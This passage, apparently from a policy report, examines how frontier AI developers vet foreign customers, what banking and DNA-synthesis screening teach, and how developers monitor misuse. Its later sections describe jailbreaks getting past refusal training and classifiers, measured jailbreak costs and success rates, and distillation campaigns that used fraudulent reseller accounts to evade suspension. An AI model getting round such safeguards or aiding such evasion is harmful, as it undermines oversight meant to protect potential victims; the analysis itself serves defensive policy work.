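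Buying a security key should be a smaller obstacle. In September, the key maker Yubico (2026) extended its discounted OpenAI bundle to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Keys from other makers also work if they meet OpenAI's standard.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional block to cover companies' ownership as well as their location. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore that Chinese companies used to get around controls and acquire American technology. An Anthropic executive expected the change to affect revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025)), so the company was evidently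 willing to lose revenue over the restriction.

The rule bans organisations if their ownership structures "subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic says this includes entities more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those places. "Indirectly" can be read in two ways, which can give opposite answers about whether an entity is over the 50% threshold.

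Take a blocked firm, A, in Shanghai. A owns 60% of B, a holding company in Singapore, and B owns 60% of C, a software company in Germany. One way to measure A's stake in C is to multiply along the chain:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

Multiplying the stakes gives A 36% of C, which is less than half, so C can use Claude. The other reading is based on who controls each company. With 60% of B, A can normally choose B's directors. B can then choose C's directors, which means A can decide what C does, so C is blocked.

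The published wording supports blocking C. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define "indirectly", so the 50% test alone could support either answer, but that test is only an example of a wider ban on organisations subject to control, and A controls C. Anthropic's worry about legal compulsion also supports blocking C, because Beijing could pass an order to C through B, whatever share of C's profits belongs to A.

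US sanctions law reaches the same answer more mechanically. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. If A were under sanctions, B would be blocked because A owns 60% of it, and C would then be blocked because B owns 60% of it. In one of OFAC's examples, a blocked person owns half of a company that holds 40% of another. OFAC counts the whole 40% as the blocked person's, rather than multiplying the percentages to get 20%.

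Under OFAC's method, if blocked persons own less than 50% of a company, that company's stakes in other companies don't count. ACSS, a professional association for sanctions specialists, repeats an OFAC example in which a blocked person owns 25% of each of two companies, and those two each own half of a third. None of the three is blocked. Multiplying stakes along the chain can be stricter than OFAC's method. If a blocked firm owns 40% of B, B owns 60% of C, and the blocked firm also owns 30% of C directly, then multiplying along the chain and adding the direct stake gives 24% + 30% = 54%. Under OFAC's method, B is not blocked, so its stake doesn't count, and C is not blocked either because the direct stake is only 30%.

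OFAC's ownership threshold is 50% and Anthropic's is more than 50%, so a joint venture split exactly in half meets only OFAC's. OFAC's rule covers only ownership and does not block a company merely because a blocked person runs it, although OFAC warns that Americans still can't sign a contract with that person. Anthropic's ban on "control" is wider and less predictable. For example, a European start-up with a 40% Chinese shareholder and two directors appointed by that shareholder can't tell from the announcement whether it may use Claude.

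The Commerce Department has written a similar rule for exports. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically extend the restrictions on companies on its Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, as Thomson Reuters explains. The department suspended the rule in November 2025. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* gives 10 November 2026 as the date for its return, barring an extension of the suspension.

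Any ownership rule depends on finding the owners. C knows that B owns most of it, but Anthropic also has to find out that A owns most of B. If B's country does not make shareholders public, Anthropic has to take C's word for who owns B or pay an investigator.

### Resellers and cloud companies

Many customers buy AI through another company, which may know them better than the developer does. Anthropic lets customers build its models into products for their own users, but those users must also comply with its policy on supported countries. It also forbids resale without its approval. It is harder to tell how this works when a large cloud company sells the model. When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that the company had not explained how it would enforce the rule around global cloud resellers.

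OpenAI has a clearer arrangement for Daybreak. Customers can use it through Amazon's cloud service, but OpenAI still has to approve them. OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on Amazon's checks, though it has to do the extra work itself.

Security firms can also use the models on a client's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that includes Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. The partner uses the model to find and fix the client's weaknesses, and the client never gets direct access. A foreign hospital that could not pass the checks, or could not afford the security they require, might get much of the benefit this way. But it would have to let a contractor into its systems and would build up less expertise of its own.

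### Evidence from unofficial resellers

People resell access without permission. The best evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models in restricted regions without documenting where they get it.

The researchers began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those services and followed the results until no new ones appeared. In total, they found 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the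 time of writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth. They bought access to eight models from each and used a fingerprinting method that estimates which model is running from how it answers certain questions. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, it matched the right model only loosely. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

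These data are a warning to buyers about fraud, but they also give developers reason to worry about leakage. Eighteen of the 24 combinations were sold as OpenAI or Google models (the rest were from DeepSeek), and in 15 of those 18 the buyer seems to have got a real American model, though not always the right one. The fingerprint matched the advertised model, closely or loosely, in 11 cases and another OpenAI or Google model in four. The other three appeared to be cheaper models from Chinese developers.

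The fingerprints support this conclusion but don't prove it. The method was right 96% of the time on services whose true model the researchers knew, but they tested only three services and did not test Claude. They found the resellers through academic code, so the study doesn't measure how much access is resold overall or how much of it goes to people with harmful aims. Still, it shows that geoblocking and the checks in place at the time left room for an open market. The data run to December 2025, before OpenAI's hardware keys and Anthropic's ID checks, and no comparable study has measured whether these measures have shrunk the market.

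### US rules for cloud companies

The checks described so far are mostly the developers' own policies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making some of them law for cloud companies. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who rented computing power to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The reporting duty was based on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks were based on an order from his first term.

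A Chinese company that is barred from importing an advanced chip can try to use one remotely by renting time on it in another country. Under the remote-access bill that Congress was considering in June 2026, a cloud company would have to know who its customers were, and probably who owned them, to tell which ones needed a licence.

### What a foreign government could add

A developer can refuse a customer or close an account, but it needs a government to arrest a reseller or make a company reveal its owners.

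A government could probably help most by providing a company register that lists beneficial owners, has verified entries, and is open to foreign developers. In the example above, a reliable register in Singapore would show that A owned most of B. Anthropic would not need to trust C's account of its own ownership, and an honest company could easily prove that it was eligible.

Digital identity could help individuals in the same way, since a developer could check a signed credential with the government that issued it instead of examining a photograph of a card. The EU already grades such schemes by how much confidence they deserve, and Biometric Update reports that one of them, Smart-ID, has been recognized at the "high" level. But Anthropic does not currently accept digital IDs, so a government should get developers to agree to use its scheme before expecting wider access.

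Better identity systems might make developers willing to serve some countries they now exclude. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it tells people whose accounts are excluded that it can't approve them under its current "identity-verification and eligibility requirements". It doesn't say which requirement a given country fails, so a government whose citizens are excluded could reasonably ask.

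Governments can also vouch for an organisation's purpose. OpenAI's terms for government users cover work that supports "government-validated protected infrastructure". A ministry that keeps a credible list of the country's power companies, hospitals and water utilities could therefore give a developer better evidence than the applicant's own description.

Contracts do little to deter anonymous resellers, who can open another account if they lose one. Prosecution, with the risk of a fine or prison sentence, is a stronger deterrent if the reseller's country treats unauthorised resale as an offence and its police give it some priority. However, many of the resellers' customers are in China, and a government elsewhere can act only against sellers or payments within its reach.

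These checks work only if the developer trusts the government concerned. A state that wants a frontier model for its own hackers can issue them genuine passports in false names and register a genuine company to employ them, and all of their documents would pass the checks.

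## How customer checks have worked in banking and gene synthesis

Banks and synthetic DNA suppliers checked their customers to protect public safety long before AI developers did. The law requires banks to do this, while DNA suppliers have mostly done it voluntarily. In both industries, researchers have posed as customers to test whether the checks work.

### The rules against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, writes the international rules, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Each country puts the rules into its own law and supervises its own banks. A bank has to establish who a customer is and who really owns it, watch the account for unusual payments, and report suspicious ones to a government office called a financial intelligence unit. A customer can't sue a bank for reporting in good faith, and the bank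 must not tell the customer about the report.

The standard, FATF's *Recommendations* (2012), calls for a risk-based approach, which means checking riskier customers more closely. An amendment in February 2025 also requires countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower.

Countries evaluate one another's compliance, and FATF draws directly on the results for its public lists (FinIntegrity, *Understanding the FATF*, 2026). A country on the "grey list" has promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates, and FATF monitors it more closely in the meantime (FATF, 2026).

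### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business. Most shell companies are lawful, but one that nobody can trace to an owner is useful for hiding bribes or evading sanctions. Corporate service providers set up companies for clients, and the FATF rules require someone to know who those clients are.

In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other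 versions made the consultant look riskier.

Of the providers that replied, 22% asked for no identification. Another 26% asked for some identification, but less than the certified photo ID that the researchers counted as compliant. If non-replies count as refusals, a customer had to contact about 12 providers to get one offer of an untraceable company.

Contrary to the usual assumptions, such an offer was hardest to get in tax havens, where it took about 25 approaches, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones. A later paper by some of the same researchers puts the figure for rich countries at around 10, which doesn't change the order. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the separate American sample of 1,722 providers, only ten replies met the full standard.

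Supervision probably explains these results. Several places that regulate these providers had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them. Tax havens had also spent years under pressure from richer countries to tighten their rules. Wealth doesn't explain the results, since poorer countries did better than rich ones.

The providers were not good at telling customers apart either. These are the results outside the separate American sample, as a share of all approaches:

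| Customer in the email | Offer with no ID | Request for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Works in government procurement in a very corrupt country | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Works for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, citizen of a country associated with terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

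Providers offered to set up a company without ID for the customer who looked corrupt as often as for the baseline customer, and they asked the corrupt-looking customer for proper documents less often. The customer who looked like a terrorist financier had more trouble getting an anonymous company, but partly because fewer providers replied. Not replying is weak evidence of caution, because more than 90% of the providers that had never replied also ignored a harmless question from the researchers.

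Reminding providers of the FATF rules made little difference. Mentioning the US tax authority to American providers reduced the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%, but mostly because they replied less often. Hardly any of them asked for more documents.

The researchers did not buy any companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. But they asked in every email which documents the provider needed, and a provider that intended to check had good reason to answer.

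### Ten more years of rules

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared these results with a second round in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws on company ownership. No-ID offers rose slightly, from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, while fully compliant replies fell from 9.7% to 5.6% and refusals increased. The two pools of providers were different, so I would not conclude that things got worse, but these numbers show no clear improvement.

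Public registers of company owners were a popular reform that decade. Britain's register did not require proof, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

Banks did little better than company providers. In a follow-up, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the real owner. Requests that showed signs of terrorist financing got fewer replies and more refusals. Overall, though, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished high-risk from low-risk companies. They suggest that banks follow habit and routine rather than weighing each customer's risk.

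### What the system stops and what it costs

In the best-known estimate, Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the share of criminal proceeds that the authorities recover at less than 0.1%, and finds that businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. Both figures depend on rough guesses about the size of the criminal economy. They also leave out deterrence, such as when a drug dealer keeps cash at home because no bank will take it.

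Officials who run the system also have doubts about it. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate", and that checking often became box-ticking. The checks could still deter some crime, but this is a poor result for so much paperwork.

### How banks left whole countries

Checks can also drive suppliers away from honest customers. A small bank in Samoa usually can't send dollars abroad by itself, so it holds an account with a larger international bank, called a correspondent, which makes the payment. The correspondent has to check the small bank and worry about that bank's customers.

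Suppose a correspondent bank earns $40,000 a year from a small bank's account and spends $50,000 a year on compliance checks for it. It will close the account even if the small bank has never handled a suspicious payment. The possibility of a large fine gives it another reason to do so. Dropping whole groups of customers or countries in this way is called de-risking.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) reports that the number of correspondent banking relationships fell by about 30% worldwide between 2011 and 2022, and by about 60% in the South Pacific. Timor-Leste lost 78% of its relationships, Fiji 66% and Vanuatu 65%. The worldwide volume of payments through these networks rose by 61%, so a lack of demand did not cause the decline.

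Money-laundering checks were only part of the reason banks withdrew from some countries. Banks were also simplifying their businesses, and small countries offered little profit. Geoblocking is hard to interpret because it involves the same mixture of motives.

Countries that lost links did not always lose service. Fiji was under little pressure despite its losses, partly because large foreign banks run most of its banking and can usually reach the major currencies through their parent companies. Local banks had a harder time, and two small ones in Tonga lost their dollar accounts. Similarly, the local branch of a multinational could keep its access to AI while a domestic firm in the same country can't get any.

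The harm extends to banks' customers. In *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues found that when banks in emerging Europe lost their correspondent banks, the firms that used those banks exported less. The firms made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and some closed.

### What brought the banks back

The clearest success is Nauru, which gained a new bank after its only one announced that it was leaving. Australian officials looked for a replacement, and searched harder after a large delegation from the Bank of China visited, as Dziedzic reported for the ABC. Australia and Nauru signed a treaty, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia opened there in August 2025. Nauru also promised to strengthen its money-laundering controls, according to DFAT's *Opening of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s presence in Nauru* (2025). The timing suggests that rivalry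 with China did at least as much as the promised controls to bring the new bank.

Australia addressed a bank's risk rather than its customers' paperwork when it gave ANZ, a large Australian bank, a ten-year guarantee worth up to A$2 billion for its Pacific operations. ANZ pays an annual fee for the guarantee and agreed to invest another A$50 million in the region (ANZ, 2025). The OECD's *Safeguarding financial access in the Pacific by engaging Australian banks* credits the guarantee with encouraging ANZ to stay in nine countries. The Australian Treasury thought a payout was very unlikely.

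A third remedy is a backup service. The World Bank is financing a US$68 million project to hire a correspondent for Pacific banks that lose their own. To qualify, a bank must show that it has lost a link in a major currency and meets agreed compliance standards. The project began in April 2025, and the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records three shortlisted bidders but no signed contract by the end of 2025. *Pacific advances efforts to strengthen banking links* (Ganivatu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the project covered eight countries and its steering committee was discussing the next phase of work.

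Better compliance probably helped in all these places, but there is no clear case where it alone brought a bank back. Where banks resumed or continued service, a government had also changed the commercial or political incentives.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants, written in the letters A, C, G and T. The supplier makes the DNA and mails it to the laboratory. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or encode toxins, so a careful supplier checks both the order and the customer.

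Software compares each ordered gene sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert looks at any worrying match. The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate reason to order the sequence. It needs both checks because vaccine researchers also order pieces of dangerous viruses.

The main industry standard is the Harmonized Screening Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which suppliers founded in 2009. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Membership is voluntary, and a customer turned away by a member can try a supplier outside the group.

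Tests of gene synthesis screening have found serious gaps. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2024) describes an FBI-approved exercise in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of a dangerous virus. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They told the software makers before publishing, and updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Because many suppliers rely on the same few screening tools, fixing one can protect a large part of the industry.

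Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory:

- **United States.** A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then promised a screening requirement for federally funded institutions and a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.
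- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

### What AI developers could copy

A shared standard is valuable because customers can shop around. In the shell-company experiment, 8.4% of approaches in the international sample produced an offer with no ID. If every supplier had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* suppliers would fail is:

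1 − (1 − 0.084)ⁿ

The figure is 23% for three suppliers and 65% for twelve. Frontier developers could close the gaps between them more easily than thousands of company providers could, because there are only a few of them. But every cloud company or reseller that approves customers independently adds to the number of suppliers, so a shared standard would have to cover them too.

Developers could also share the names of customers they have caught cheating, as the US plan proposes for DNA suppliers. This would stop a banned customer from moving to a competitor. But an error like the technical fault that removed some OpenAI members' cyber access could then shut someone out of every frontier model, so a shared list needs a way to appeal.

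Audits look like the most promising practice to borrow for countries that want more access. The shell-company results suggest that test purchases are a much better guide to how well a country's firms check customers than the country's reputation is. A government could license local AI resellers, have outsiders pose as dubious customers, and publish how many were accepted. Good results would give developers evidence that they can't get from the country's location, but bad results might make them avoid the whole country, as banks sometimes do when a country is on the grey list.

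Suppliers also need some protection when they follow the rules but a customer deceives them. The legal protection for banks that report suspicions doesn't cover fines for weak checks, and fear of those fines is one reason banks left the Pacific. A developer might take on more foreign customers if its government promised not to punish it for an honest mistake made after it had carried out agreed checks. For an American developer, that promise would have to come from the US government, just as ANZ's guarantee came from the Australian government rather than the Pacific states.

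Some of the DNA screening model doesn't transfer to AI. A DNA supplier can compare an order with a database of dangerous sequences, but a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from a thief. AI developers can partly make up for this by monitoring how customers use a model. A DNA supplier can't see what a customer does with an order after posting it, so it has to do nearly all its checks before the sale. A developer that serves a model through an API can keep checking, as a bank does with an account, so it could accept a customer on less evidence and start with limited access. If the developer hands over the weights, it can no longer monitor use and, like the DNA supplier, has to do nearly all its checks beforehand.

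## Detecting misuse and copying by customers

Serving a model through an API lets the developer keep checking how customers use it. These checks are the developer's main protection against misuse and distillation by customers who passed or evaded the identity checks. But they require the developer to see what its customers are doing, and many foreign governments and banks would rather it didn't.

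### From refusal to suspension

Developers first train the model to decline dangerous requests. This works without anyone reading customers' conversations, so it doesn't reduce their privacy, but a jailbreak can defeat it.

Safety classifiers are the next layer, and they work during the conversation. Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 to tell apart four kinds of request:

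| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
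| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or captured malware | Allow |

The wording of a high-risk request doesn't show who is asking, so Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate. Identity checks and classifiers can partly replace each other, so vetted customers get looser filters.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. If the classifier started blocking exactly where requests become dangerous, even a small misjudgement could let a dangerous one through. Anthropic instead starts blocking at a lower level of risk, so most small misjudgements let through something harmless. The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier's threshold usually unlocks nothing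 that an attacker needs. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and considered all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind. The drawback is that the model also refuses some reasonable requests from honest users.

Developers differ a lot in how well these two layers work. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

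Even strong safeguards fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, so a developer also needs to notice an account that keeps trying.

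The later analysis covers many past conversations and compares accounts. Software can flag an account that has repeatedly triggered the classifiers, or several accounts that share a payment card and send similar requests. Investigators then review the flagged accounts and try to work out who is behind them. If they conclude that the customer broke the rules, the developer can suspend the account.

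The developer may also warn others, as Anthropic has promised to warn the US government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *Progress Update*, they have since shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things. An attack technique that stops working on one developer's model may therefore stop working on rival models too.

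### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common scale on which to settle it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) attributes the order against foreign access partly to Anthropic's failure to fix the problem at once. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

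- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level. They can raise it if they think it understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

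The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before that date would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By that rule, the jailbreak behind the June order would probably have been rated CJS-0 too, since weaker models produced the same results in Anthropic's tests. An official who accepted the scale and those tests would have had little reason to cut off every foreign user. But an official might reasonably object that Anthropic wrote the scale and ran the tests. The draft also does not specify who decides whether to raise a level.

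Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. At the start of December 2026, this was the most recent version and was still a proposal.

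A shared scale does not oblige developers to fix anything. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks outside researchers report, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so the complaints come from someone with unusually good access. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

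Foreign customers would gain most if the US government also adopted the scale. If the government published the level at which it would restrict a model, a customer in Brazil could judge its risk of losing service. Neither Anthropic's draft nor an industry standard can require the government to publish that level.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious customers are rare, so even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

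100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

So a flagged account has less than a 1% chance of being malicious. If the developer suspended every flagged account, it would shut out about 105 innocent customers for each malicious one and still miss five malicious customers in total. If an analyst instead spent an hour on each flagged account, the reviews would take about five years of full-time work.

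If a second, equally accurate check makes different mistakes from the first, it would leave about 90 of the true alarms and only 10 of the false ones. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, a student practising for a security exam may well look suspicious to both checks.

The numbers are very different for a small pool of verified organisations, such as 1,000 with one malicious member. The last row assumes that the developer makes its detector more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of malicious customers but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

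| Customers | Malicious | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million accounts | 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 verified organisations | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| The same 1,000, with a more sensitive detector | 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 2% |

Alarms in the middle row are more reliable because I assumed that one organisation in 1,000 is malicious, compared with one account in 100,000 among the public. Good vetting should lower that rate, and then nearly every alarm would be false again. The small pool helps by reducing the workload. A developer can telephone 50 customers about their alarms, but not 10,000, so it can use the more sensitive detector.

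A foreign government could help by offering a list of 1,000 hospitals, utilities and banks, each with a named security contact who answers the phone. These customers would be much easier to monitor than the same number of anonymous accounts. The list would also protect them, since the developer could ask about a strange request before suspending anyone.

### How distillation shows up

Copying is harder to spot than an attempted cyberattack because each request can be harmless. A company can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. It can also ask the stronger model to write practice tasks, or to grade the weaker model's answers so that the weaker model learns from the grades.

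Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a typical prompt from such an attack, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights supported by complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but in an attack, variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic looks for this concentration and repetition, and for content that would be especially valuable as training data. It also looks for requests to write out reasoning step by step, because a record of how a strong model reasons is useful for training a weaker one.

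In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude in this way:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Technical data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, image recognition | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
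| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Technical data, plus timing that fitted its public product plans |

The three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could legitimately reach that number, so a limit on each account's use would not have stopped them. Patterns across the accounts exposed them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in sync.

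Anthropic does not sell in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Suspending accounts therefore works much better against a named customer with a registered office than against a network like this one.

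Other developers have reported similar cases. Lawfare mentions a campaign of 100,000 queries against Google's Gemini. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood describes a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models.

Anthropic has responded by building detectors for coordinated accounts and tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that copiers had exploited most. It also shares technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This sounds difficult, and Anthropic reports no results.

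An honest foreign company can look a bit like a customer trying to copy the model. A bank that uses Claude to sort customer complaints, for example, also sends nearly the same prompt tens of thousands of times. But the bank would normally use a few accounts under its own name and could explain the repetition. The risk of being mistaken for a copier is another reason for a large foreign customer to tell the developer about its plans before it starts.

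### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on the copying of AI models. It named six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberInsider, the agencies said the copying had begun by late 2024 and counted millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. Other developers can therefore search their own records for the same signs.

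The agencies wrote that these copying campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, as quoted by CyberScoop. If Chinese developers do depend on answers from American models, then every poorly monitored account abroad helps them keep up, and strict limits on foreign customers make more sense. If they could do nearly as well without those answers, the limits greatly burden honest customers and achieve little.

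American officials have been inconsistent about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation produces models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also acknowledged in the memo that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

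China's embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports. Chinese officials have also reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is. Anthropic agrees that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects that these companies lied to get access and broke its terms.

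I find the evidence that large-scale copying happened much stronger than the evidence about how much it helped. Anthropic can count exchanges and trace accounts, but only MiniMax could test how well its model would have performed without the 13 million answers. The number of requests is also a poor guide to how much copying helped, because DeepSeek made about one request for every 87 of MiniMax's. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer. It supports export controls on chips and argues that China's progress should not count as evidence against those controls, because much of that progress came from copying.

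### What developers catch late or miss

Developers' threat reports are the best public evidence that monitoring works, but they describe only the cases that someone caught. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic could therefore see MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic presents such early detection as an exception. It also doesn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges took place before it noticed, and it can't take back the answers MiniMax collected in them.

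Anthropic also stopped the state-sponsored hacking campaign of September 2025 only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. Monitoring after the fact limits how long misuse lasts but can't undo what has already happened.

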